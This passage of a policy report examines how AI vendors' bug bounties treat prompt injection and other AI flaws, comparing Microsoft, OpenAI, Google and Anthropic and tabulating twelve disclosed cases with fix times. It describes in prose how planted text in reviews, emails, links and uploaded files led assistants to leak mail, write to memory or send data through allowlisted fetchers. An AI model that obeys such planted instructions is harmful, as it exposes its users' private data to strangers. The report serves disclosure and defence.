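| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

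These numbers are small. Prompt injection came up only 14 times, so if two vendors changed their minds, the accepted share would move from 71% to 57% or 86%. The accepted shares for data access and jailbreaking are far enough apart that a few such changes would not reverse their order.

The rows also overlap. If text in a hotel review gets a stranger into Ana's mailbox, the flaw is both a prompt injection and a data access flaw, and the researcher can choose which to list first in the report. The pattern fits a view, discussed by Piao and colleagues and shared by defenders of ordinary disclosure norms, that the result is what matters. On this view, vendors exclude rude or false answers because these were never security failures, just as it isn't a security failure when a spell-checker corrects an abusive letter.

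### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

The study sorts the vendors into three profiles. It calls 46 of them proactive, because they tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage reports and explain with examples what they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, exclude AI issues from the main programme but provide an unpaid channel for them.

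The largest profile consists of 115 vendors whose policies do not mention AI flaws. These vendors may still accept reports of such flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched one in which a prompt injection led to code running on the user's machine. Of the 115 vendors, 49 use a bounty platform whose report form has categories for AI flaws, so a researcher can file a report without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.

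The study calls the remaining 103 vendors restrictive, which is a little misleading because only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel for any kind of flaw. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, described this exclusion as temporary.

Policies that mention AI are also more complete in other ways. About 65% of them commit to response times, compared with 31% of policies that do not mention AI, and 67% offer a safe harbour, compared with 18%. Companies with more developed programmes are more likely to have considered AI, so mentioning AI probably doesn't cause the difference. The figures imply that only about 54 of the 264 vendors in the sample, or one in five, promise researchers any legal protection.

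### Why vendors exclude AI flaws

Eight vendors said the excluded flaws had no demonstrated security impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five objected that the flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Four considered the risk low, including GitHub, which accepts it "as a security/usability trade-off". Two said they could not patch the flaws directly.

Some of these reasons justify closing a report better than others. A vendor can reasonably close a report about a flaw that affects no one. But when a vendor says a flaw has no direct patch, Ana is still at risk, and the vendor could still limit what the assistant may do while it reads a stranger's text. Piao and colleagues observe that such statements suggest vendors are shipping products they acknowledge they may never fully fix. The argument that the behaviour is expected depends on who expects it. The vendor's engineers may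 know that a model sometimes follows instructions on a web page, but Ana probably doesn't.

The team also compared the policies with 320 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the database depends heavily on news coverage and may never include a leak in a mail connector that the vendor fixed quietly. The study covers only vendors' written policies, not how their staff decided individual reports.

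### Changes since August 2025

The study's policy data end in August 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all changed their terms since then. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists six later revisions, most of them small. Microsoft made a much larger change in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), which made critical flaws in any of its online services eligible for payment. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft broadens bug bounty scope to include any vulnerability affecting its services* (2025) dates the announcement to 11 December. Google moved AI flaws out of its programme for product abuse and into a separate one, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

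Not every change widened the scope. Google paused part of its open-source programme after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). An overworked vendor can close a reporting channel even when it still agrees that the flaws count as vulnerabilities.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | Microsoft removes "model manipulation" from the flaw types in its Copilot bounty |
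| October 2025 | Google opens a separate reward programme for AI flaws |
| 16 October 2025 | Microsoft updates its list of Copilot products and drops Copilot Pro, which it no longer sells |
| 27 October 2025 | Microsoft adds Copilot Mode in its Edge browser to the bounty |
| 20 November 2025 | OpenAI publishes its policy on CVEs, acknowledgement and confidentiality |
| 11 December 2025 | Microsoft brings all its online services into scope by default |
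| 17 February to 18 March 2026 | Microsoft runs a bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, open only to participants in a hacking event |
| 25 March 2026 | OpenAI launches its Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts prompt injection by third parties |
| 7 May 2026 | Anthropic closes its unpaid reporting programme and directs all reports to its bug bounty |
| October 2026 | Google temporarily stops taking product reports through its open-source programme |
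| 20 October 2026 | Microsoft links Copilot awards to its requirements for complete reports |

### What the four vendors accept now

OpenAI is the most explicit about integrations. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the new programme covers flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that could cause material harm, as well as products such as the Atlas browser and the Codex coding agent. DIGIT's examples of such harm are unauthorised data access and actions under someone else's account. If one customer can open another's data because the server doesn't check who owns it, OpenAI wants the flaw reported to its security programme instead.

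Microsoft's bounty coverage depends on which Copilot the researcher tests. The standing bounty covers the consumer product, tested with a personal account, on the web, in Edge, in mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, is more likely to hold a company's mail and documents. Microsoft offered a dedicated bounty for it in 2026, but only for a month and only to participants in an event.

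The December rule partly fills that gap. It covers critical flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on Microsoft's online services, whether the faulty code belongs to Microsoft, another company or an open-source project. This suits integrations, because a researcher can report what happened to the user without first proving whose code was wrong. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported that the policy had brought in more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards. Those awards made up about 4% of the more than $20 million Microsoft paid out over the year. The December announcement contains no commitment on flaws rated below critical, and Microsoft rates many prompt injections one step lower because the victim has to click something.

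Google has accepted reports of some prompt injections since at least 2023, when it put them in scope if the victim could not see them and they changed the victim's account or assets (Google, 2023). At the time, Google handled these flaws as abuse risks, which its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes from security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often part of a useful feature and needs protection against large-scale misuse. The injection in Ana's case fits the abuse category poorly, because the useful feature is reading a hotel page, not acting on a stranger's instructions. Chrome's reward programme now also has categories for AI features.

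Anthropic is the least specific of the four, and its bounty policy of May 2026 does not mention prompt injection or connectors. The policy covers Anthropic's infrastructure and code, and excludes issues with model content and responses. An instruction in a web page that reaches a mail connector involves both the code and the model's response. A researcher's report would have a better chance of being accepted if it described the missing check in the product, such as the lack of any approval before a message is sent, rather than how the model responded to the text.

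Anthropic also treats flaws in previews and beta releases as "non-core" for the first month after release, which gives researchers less reason to examine a new integration when outsiders have tested it least.

### Proof, replies and publication

All four vendors want evidence of harm to someone other than the researcher. Microsoft generally does not pay for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and it requires every flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product.

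OpenAI's announcement does not say how many attempts a researcher must make to meet its 50% reproducibility rule. In ten attempts, a flaw that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. A researcher with a borderline case could therefore pass or fail by luck, and could improve the odds by running several batches and reporting the best one. OpenAI could avoid this by setting the number of attempts in advance.

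OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, and Anthropic promises to do the same. Neither sets a deadline for deciding whether a flaw is valid, and Microsoft's Copilot rules give no response time. A researcher who receives an acknowledgement knows that the report arrived, but has little idea when Ana's mail will be safe.

Google leaves researchers the most freedom to publish, an approach Brown and Jaycox summarised as "we buy bugs, not silence". It also comments on draft write-ups that researchers share with it. Microsoft requires coordinated disclosure and usually does not pay for flaws that are already public. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for confidentiality first and discuss publication later. In mid-2024 OpenAI told researchers in its security bounty that it aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report, but its November 2025 policy does not specify a number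 of days.

A vendor can also pay a bounty for a reported flaw without disclosing the flaw publicly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* accused all three companies of doing this with flaws in AI agents. A bounty payment shows that a vendor took the flaw seriously, but users may never hear of it.

### What an integration flaw is worth

Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, up to $20,000 for a critical access-control flaw, and up to $30,000 for critical code injection. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. Suppose a stranger obtains Ana's mail through Copilot, and Microsoft rates the flaw critical. The report could earn up to $20,000 if the server failed to check who owned the mailbox, but only up to $8,000 if Copilot followed an instruction in a web page, even though Ana loses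 the same messages in both cases.

OpenAI's two programmes differ even more. The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for a serious and consistently reproducible flaw, and OpenAI expects the researcher to recommend a fix. The security bounty pays up to $100,000. OpenAI's triage staff can change which programme handles a report, and that choice may affect the reward as much as the flaw does.

Google pays more for comparable harm. According to SecurityWeek, reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products can earn $20,000, and reporting one that steals sensitive data can earn $15,000. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the maximum for an outstanding report as $30,000. Google's AI bug bounty programme does not reward reports of hallucinations or other content problems.

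Anthropic's May 2026 policy contains no general price list, but it sets some small awards that matter for integrations. If Anthropic passes a flaw to another company and that company fixes it, the researcher may receive $100. The award is also $100 when Anthropic responds to a report only by describing the risk in its documentation. A researcher who finds a serious flaw on the mail provider's side of a connector would do better to report it to the mail provider, if that company has a bounty.

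Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and only four paid less. The team suggests that the lower rates may reflect a belief that AI flaws do less damage or are easier to find.

### Three disputes over expected behaviour

OpenAI has changed part of its bug bounty scope. In 2024 it told bounty researchers that issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they had a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. OpenAI argued that model safety problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time, and it asked people to report them through a feedback form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

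That argument is convincing when a model says something offensive, but less so when the model has access to a mailbox. Engineers may not be able to make a model immune to hostile text, but they can add a confirmation step before it sends mail. OpenAI accepted much of this point with its March 2026 programme, which it keeps separate from its security bounty.

Anthropic and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether a setting in Claude Code creates a vulnerability. The setting lets the assistant edit files without asking each time, and other software on the same computer may later run some of those files. Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability and says the user who turned the setting on is responsible. In Anthropic's favour, the user chose to skip approvals, and the setting would be pointless if the assistant still had to ask about every edit. But someone who agrees to unattended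 edits may not realise that an edit can lead to a program running, especially when a stranger's text prompted the edit. Anthropic could add the missing check for whether another program will run the file and ask for approval only in those cases, which would keep the setting useful for everything else.

Google and Microsoft have disagreed about whether exposing a system prompt counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft says it does not, whereas in 2023 Google accepted such reports if the prompt contained sensitive information. Microsoft's rule discourages a flood of reports about harmless text, and a well-designed product should not keep secrets in its system prompt anyway. But not every product is well designed. If a connector's instructions contained a password, a researcher could report the exposure itself under Google's rule, but would need to show what the password opens under Microsoft's.

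### Safe harbour and the demand for proof

Vendors ask researchers to prove that a flaw could cause serious harm without causing any. Anthropic lets them exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove that it exists. They may not attack anyone else's account or keep any data they come across. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules in good faith, but it alone decides whether they did.

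A researcher can satisfy both demands by owning all the accounts in the test. For the hotel review, the researcher would set up a test mailbox with invented messages and host the page privately. For a flaw between customers, the researcher would register as both Ana and Ben and check whether one account could read the other's records. Microsoft asks researchers to create test accounts and, where possible, label them as security research, which should help its staff distinguish a test from an attack.

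The mail provider is a harder problem, because it has not agreed to the test. OpenAI requires any testing of MCP risks to comply with the terms of the third parties involved. If the provider's terms prohibit security testing, a researcher could break OpenAI's rules by testing OpenAI's connector, even with invented mail. Some connectors may therefore get no outside testing unless the provider also has a disclosure policy, and the sample of 264 AI vendors suggests that many companies don't have one.

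In 2024, OpenAI's safe harbour covered research on model issues that the company refused to pay for. Vendors that exclude prompt injection from their bounties could offer the same legal protection, which costs them much less than rewards and still allows the research to continue.

### One hotel review, two reports

Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a hotel review, and Ana asks the assistant to summarize the page. The instruction might make the assistant leave out the complaints about bedbugs and call the hotel the best in town, or it might make the assistant send one of Ana's private emails to the stranger. In both cases, the assistant fails to separate the stranger's text from Ana's request. In the second, it also fails to check that Ana asked it to send a message.

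Microsoft lists influence over a model's output as one possible impact of prompt injection but doesn't give it a severity rating in its table. The Copilot bounty pays only for flaws rated moderate or higher, so the false summary would probably earn nothing. Microsoft also accepts reports of misleading content, but it doesn't pay for them, and that category concerns attempts to deceive the public, so it may not cover a case involving one hotel.

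The email theft clearly qualifies as a vulnerability. It would be rated critical if Ana had to do nothing, with a maximum reward of $8,000, and important if she had to click, with a maximum of $4,000. Microsoft does not explain whether asking for a summary counts as interaction, so it is unclear which maximum would apply if that was all Ana did.

OpenAI would probably reject the false summary too, because the agent neither leaks data nor takes a harmful action. The researcher could ask for an exception by showing a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. The email attack fits the Safety Bug Bounty exactly if it works at least half the time. If it worked in only three out of ten attempts, the researcher would have to argue for it under the broader category of plausible and material harm.

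Google's 2023 criteria might cover the false summary, because they accept injections into tools whose responses are "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". But that wording seems to fit a tool that screens job applicants better than a hotel summary that Ana reads for herself. The email would very likely count, either as theft of sensitive data or as an unauthorised change to her account.

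Anthropic would almost certainly close a report of the false summary as an issue with the model's response. Its response to a report of the email is harder to predict, since the policy mentions neither injections nor connectors. A report that identified the missing approval step would describe a flaw in the product's code, which is in scope.

A flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it makes the assistant give out data or act on an account. Vendors can test for that more easily than they can judge whether an answer is misleading, and the rule protects the mailbox, which is what most users would worry about. But it is a poor measure of harm. Ana could lose the cost of a holiday because of the false summary, while the stolen email might be a newsletter. The rule also gives a researcher who has only changed a summary a reason to keep going until the text reaches the mailbox. The vendor can then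 close the report by adding a confirmation before the assistant sends mail, even though the assistant still follows instructions from a hotel review.

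## How long fixes take, and how long a report should stay private

A vendor may take months to fix a flaw even when it could repair its own servers in an afternoon. Microsoft took between three and nearly nine months to fix each of three flaws in its Copilot assistants, and OpenAI took 51 days to fix one in Codex, its coding agent. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, had not fixed a flaw in its Rovo assistant 74 days after learning of it. A researcher who keeps a flaw private for that long risks an attacker finding it before it is fixed.

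### Twelve cases with dates

The table lists twelve cases in order of publication. Where only the month is known, the number of days is a range from the shortest possible interval to the longest. A dash marks an unknown date or identifier. Finders seldom publish the date of the vendor's first reply, so the table has no column for it.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Published | Days from report to fix | CVE |
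|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90 to 150 | CVE-2025-32711 |
| US government test of ChatGPT Agent | 2025 | 2025 | September 2025 | 1 business day | — |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | 135 | — |
| Gemini panel in Chrome | Late 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | Under 90 | CVE-2026-0628 |
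| Outbound channel, ChatGPT | — | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | — | — |
| Branch-name flaw, Codex | 16 December 2025 | 5 February 2026 | By March 2026 | 51 | — |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | — | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | — | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Uploaded-file flaw, Rovo | 23 May 2026 | Unfixed at publication | 5 August 2026 | More than 74 | — |
| RovoBlast, Rovo | — | 8 July 2026 | 7 August 2026 | — | — |
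| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 | CVE-2026-24301 |
| Cross-account channel, ChatGPT | — | By 9 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | — | — |
| ReLeak, Copilot | — | — | 5 December 2026 | — | — |

Only six of the twelve have a known interval between report and fix. The table also leaves out the reports on Claude's browser extension, such as ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed, where the main question is whether the repairs held.

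### Microsoft's Copilot products

EchoLeak let a stranger take a company's data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. The victim didn't have to click anything, but did have to ask Copilot an ordinary question that made it retrieve the email. Aim Security, which found the flaw, described how the defences failed (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). A classifier meant to catch planted instructions missed ones that read as if they were written for the human recipient. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers recognised only some ways of writing them. And the allowlist of sites the page could load images from included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request.

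Those were all secondary defences. The missing authorisation check was more basic, because without it an email from outside the company could control what Copilot did with the company's internal files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began stripping links and images of this kind from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options that keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Those options are closer to the missing check, but they make Copilot less useful to someone whose work arrives by email.

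Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the whole process took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side". Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, so five months fits the time to publication better than the time to repair. Gruss explained that this kind of flaw was new, and that it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

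That explanation should have become less convincing with each new report. Varonis, a data security company, later found three flaws in Copilot that attackers could exploit through a link. A web address can include text for an assistant's input box, which makes it easy to share a search. Copilot treated this text as a request from the signed-in user without checking whether the user had seen it and chosen to send it, so anyone who could get Ana to click a link could give her assistant orders. According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported Reprompt, the earliest of the three flaws, on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026.

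Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the same mistake in the business product, along with two more failures that let the data out. Copilot made its answers safe to display only after it had finished writing them, but the browser was already displaying the unfinished text and loading its images. The image allowlist also included Bing, which would fetch an outside address much as the Teams service had done a year before. Varonis recommends cleaning the output as the browser displays it and reviewing every allowlisted site that fetches addresses supplied by users. Microsoft has said only that it fully mitigated the flaw.

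It is hard to tell how long SearchLeak took to fix. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 April 2026 and published the record on 4 June, 35 days later. But a company can reserve numbers before it knows which flaws will get them, so the reservation date doesn't show when the flaw was reported.

CoSnitch took the longest to fix, from Varonis' report in December 2025 to Microsoft's patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three missing checks. Copilot ran text from a link without waiting for the user to send it. It then used the user's connectors, including Gmail, treating the request as the user's, and could send what it found to an outside site by opening a web address that contained the data. It also let a page it was summarizing write to its permanent memory, so a stranger's instruction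 could influence later conversations. A repair would need to require confirmation for text from a link, and to stop page content from writing to memory or choosing where data goes.

Microsoft has not explained what it changed, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* noted. An article by Fame Systems mentions an unannounced partial fix in February 2026, which would mean Microsoft did some work on the flaw during the eight months. Neither Varonis's account nor Microsoft's record mentions this fix.

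Microsoft had already received the CoSnitch report when it patched Reprompt. Varonis published Reprompt in January, showing readers that a link could carry commands to Copilot Personal. CoSnitch, a related flaw in the same product, stayed open for another seven months. Microsoft may have had good engineering reasons for the delay, but it was already familiar with the problem.

Severity doesn't explain it either. Microsoft rated CoSnitch and SearchLeak critical, although both needed a click from the victim. Under its published scale for prompt injection, that would usually lower the rating to important. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) classes SearchLeak as command injection, and it classes CoSnitch the same way. A researcher who reports a one-click flaw might therefore receive a higher severity rating than the prompt injection scale suggests.

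*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 5 December 2026) reports three more similar methods of stealing data from Copilot, collectively named ReLeak.

### Two findings in Atlassian's Rovo

Rovo answers questions using data from a company's Atlassian products and connected services, such as Slack and Google Workspace. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a flaw in Rovo like those in Copilot. Rovo accepted text from a link as if the user had typed it, without warning the user, asking for confirmation or showing that the session had started from outside. A research agent built into Rovo could then send the data to any website.

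Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its own servers on 8 July 2026, and the person who reported the flaw checked the fix, according to a record on the bounty platform Bugcrowd cited by The Hacker News (2026). Varonis published 30 days later. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* that the flaw was presented at DEF CON, a hacking conference, shortly before the written analysis came out.

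PromptArmor, another security company, had a worse experience with the same vendor that summer. It reported on 23 May that instructions hidden in an uploaded file could make Rovo send tickets and documents to a stranger's website. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the company. According to *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, PromptArmor followed up several times over more than two months and got no further reply, so it published while the flaw was still open.

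Rovo's tool for opening web addresses didn't check whether an address came from the user or a search result, so Rovo could build an address out of private data and open it. Administrators could turn off web search, but that setting left the tool available. A fix would have to block addresses that the assistant composed itself and make the setting disable the tool as well as web search.

The fix for RovoBlast evidently did not stop PromptArmor's attack, which still worked four weeks later. One attack came in through a link and the other through a file, but both needed Rovo to contact an outside site. Atlassian could have made both much less harmful by restricting where Rovo can send data.

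Outsiders can't easily tell why the two reports were treated differently. Varonis reported through Bugcrowd, whose staff may have helped speed up the case, but PromptArmor's flaw may also have been harder to fix. A case number was weak evidence that anyone was working on the problem.

### Shared services behind ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs code in a container, a sealed-off environment that should belong to one account. Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, twice found a way out of the container through a supporting service.

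In the earlier case, the container could not open ordinary outside connections, but it could still look up website names, and those lookups could carry data out. Nothing limited what the lookups could contain or where they could go. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) said that one malicious prompt could expose messages and uploaded files this way. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its findings 38 days later.

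The flaw published in September crossed the boundary between customers. Different accounts' containers got software packages through the same internal service, which let one account leave information that another could read. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026), which reproduces Check Point's summary, says an attacker could use this channel to run hidden tasks in a victim's session with the victim's connected tools. In the example of Ana's assistant, Ben could send orders to her session and collect her mail without either of them visiting a hostile website.

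The attack still needed a hidden instruction in the victim's session to start it. The package service had failed to keep each account's information separate. ThreatCluster's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Enables Gmail Data Theft via Hidden Channel* (2026) reported that OpenAI took the service out of use. That is about as complete as a fix gets for this route, because no reworded instruction can use a service that no longer exists. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports Check Point's warning that other AI platforms may have similar weaknesses.

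OpenAI fixed flaws much faster in a case where it had invited the testers. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was given early access to examine ChatGPT Agent, a version of the assistant that operates a computer and browses the web for its user. CAISI found two flaws. By combining them with a hijacking of the agent, an attacker could have controlled the agent's computer for that session and acted as the user on sites where the user had logged in. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed both flaws within one business day.

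CAISI's testers already knew how OpenAI's system was built and could directly contact the people able to change it. Aim had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before it could report a flaw, and Microsoft then had to work out who should handle the report. Pre-arranged access removes much of that delay. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference in repair time, since the flaws CAISI found may have been simpler to fix, and OpenAI reported its own repair time.

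### Hosted fixes and software that users must update

Hosting spares users the wait to install a repair, but these cases give no sign that vendors produce the repair any sooner.

The same fix can reach some users later than others. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security firm found that OpenAI's Codex could run commands hidden in the name of a branch, which is a parallel version of a software project. Codex should have treated the name only as a label. The flaw affected the ChatGPT website and Codex's command-line program, developer kit and code-editor extension. OpenAI patched it on 5 February 2026. Website users had the fix as soon as OpenAI deployed it, but anyone with an old copy of the command-line program would have remained exposed until they updated it.

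Flaws in installed software therefore need a public notice. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another Codex flaw, which let an attacker run code on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious folder. OpenAI released an update and the flaw has a CVE, so a company can search its machines for the old version.

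CVE-2026-0628 falls between the two kinds. Google had built its Gemini assistant into a Chrome side panel that had more privileges than an ordinary web page. Chrome stops extensions from altering what runs in other privileged parts of the browser, but it failed to enforce that rule in the panel, so a malicious extension with modest permissions could use the panel's privileges. Google fixed the flaw in a Chrome update in January 2026, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its account in March. Chrome usually updates itself, so most users would have needed only to restart the browser.

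Fixes for Codex and Chrome took less than 90 days, while Microsoft's hosted fixes took at least 90 days in all three cases with known dates. Five cases are too few to show that vendors fix installed software faster than hosted software, and Chrome's long-established, well-staffed process for handling reports could by itself explain its speed. Still, the Microsoft cases are evidence against assuming that a vendor will fix a flaw quickly because it controls the servers.

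A hosted fix can also leave users with cleanup to do, without the update notice that would normally explain it. According to Varonis, instructions that CoSnitch had planted in Copilot's memory could remain there until the user found and deleted them. Changing the password would not remove them. Microsoft states in its record of the flaw that users need take no action, and the record does not mention entries planted before the fix. If Ana had clicked such a link in March, the August fix would have stopped new attacks but not necessarily removed the instructions already planted. She would have had good reason to check her assistant's memory, but no one would have told her to.

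### Why published cases are a biased sample

Twelve published cases from several vendors over 18 months are a small, atypical sample of what researchers have found. Google's bug bounty program alone received many more AI reports in one year.

Security companies wrote up most of the twelve cases in the table, and Varonis alone wrote up four. These companies publish research partly to sell protection, so they have little reason to write about a dull flaw that the vendor fixed in a week. Published cases will therefore tend to be serious, and complicated flaws with several failed checks probably take longer to repair. For this reason, the intervals in the table likely overstate the usual delay.

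An opposite bias makes fixes look faster than they are, because finders who wait for a fix before publishing leave out the cases that are still open. A flaw reported in October 2026 that takes a month to fix could already be public, while one that takes eight months won't appear until the middle of 2027. Nobody outside the vendors knows how many of these slow recent cases are missing.

When vendors find flaws themselves, the public usually can't tell how long the fixes took. For example, a Microsoft employee found a flaw in Copilot's business chat that could be exploited without a click from the victim. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* credits the employee and states that Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but doesn't give the date of discovery. Such fixes may be the fastest, because the finder works at the same company as the people responsible, or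 they may be slow, because no outsider is waiting to publish.

Microsoft is prominent in the table partly because it issues CVEs for flaws on its own servers, which makes its cases easier to find and date. OpenAI generally does not issue them. The table therefore doesn't show that Copilot is the least secure assistant. The long intervals are still real, but a fair comparison would need every vendor to publish the dates of each valid report and its fix.

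### How often several people find the same flaw

Keeping a report private is riskier when more people are looking for the same flaws. Anand's shop flaw had already been reported ten times. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* adds that Anand and a colleague saw people using language models find the same bugs almost simultaneously. The essay *AI is breaking two vulnerability cultures* describes another flaw that was found twice, nine hours apart.

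These examples show that duplicate discovery can be very fast, but not how common it is. Eleven people reporting the same flaw is surprising, so people are more likely to write about it than about a flaw that only one person found. A better measure would be the share of valid reports that are duplicates, and the time between the first report and the second. Vendors and bounty platforms have those figures.

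The chance that someone else has already found a flaw depends heavily on how often people find it. If they find it independently and at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one has found it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average number of days between finds. Ten reports in six weeks is one every 4.2 days. The other two rates in the table are invented for comparison. The 245 days is the midpoint of the range for CoSnitch.

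| Average time between finds | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 245 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 days (Anand's shop) | 81% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 90 days | 7% | 28% | 63% | 93% |
| 1 year | 2% | 8% | 22% | 49% |

At the pace of Anand's shop, somebody else will find the flaw within the week, so cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 achieves almost nothing, and only a faster repair helps. At one find a year, the shorter embargo lowers the chance of a second finder from 22% to 8%, but publishing before the repair makes it certain that strangers know about the flaw. A shorter embargo therefore helps users mainly if it makes the vendor work faster or lets users protect themselves. The calculation also overstates the danger, because it includes the many finders who will simply report the flaw again.

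There is limited evidence that more than one party finds the same flaw in hosted assistants. OpenAI had found the problem behind ChatGPT's outbound channel before Check Point reported it. For CoSnitch, Microsoft's record credits three people in separate entries: one of its own employees, a researcher with no listed employer, and Lior Adar of Varonis. They may all have found the same flaw, or each may have reported a different one of CoSnitch's several weaknesses. The record doesn't explain the credits. If all three found the same flaw, at least one outsider besides Varonis knew about it, even though Varonis kept it private for eight months.

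### From a patch to an attack

Anand's other example, an attack built in 30 minutes from a React patch, shows a risk that arises after a repair. Attackers have long compared the code before and after a patch to find the check the developers added, then written an input that the unpatched version lets through. A model speeds up reading the code. One demonstration by a professional analyst on one well-known framework doesn't establish an average time, but it supports Project Zero's decision to drop its 30-day pause.

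The demonstration has little direct bearing on a hosted assistant, because the patch stays on the vendor's servers. Even an attacker who worked out the change would find no unpatched copies to attack. Tom's Hardware warns that automated tools can also take apart closed-source programs. This is a concern for Chrome or the Codex command-line program because users have a copy, but nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of its package service.

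But attackers can learn about a hosted assistant in other ways, including by asking it. Varonis found CoSnitch by asking Copilot why certain attacks were impossible. Copilot described its defences when it refused, and in one refusal it disclosed an undocumented feature that turned out to work. Attackers can't question a graphics driver this way. Keeping the code secret gives less protection when anyone with an account can get the product to discuss its design.

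Published research can also help attackers find flaws, as a patch can. When Aim described EchoLeak in 2025, it printed the allowlist of sites from which Copilot could load images, which included Bing. A year later, Varonis used Bing to send data out in SearchLeak. Varonis doesn't say whether it started from Aim's list, and it could have read the list from its own browser. But anyone who had read Aim's account knew that an allowlisted site is a security hole if it fetches outside addresses, and had the names of the other sites to try.

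Microsoft had the same information earlier. Variant analysis after EchoLeak would have meant testing each site on the list for the behaviour that made the Teams service dangerous. Either Microsoft did not do this, or it missed Bing. For hosted products, the dangerous period may be between the publication of one flaw and the repair of related flaws, and a vendor can shorten that period without any change to disclosure rules.

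### What different deadlines would have done

Most of the finders in these cases waited for the repair, however long it took. A fixed deadline would have changed several outcomes.

Under a limit of 90 days from the report, Reprompt would have become public 45 days before Microsoft fixed it, and CoSnitch at least 140 days before. EchoLeak would probably also have become public before it was fixed, but the Codex flaw would have stayed private until after its fix. Under the 30-day limit that Project Zero plans for 2028, all four flaws would have become public before they were fixed. Only the CAISI findings were fixed well within that limit.

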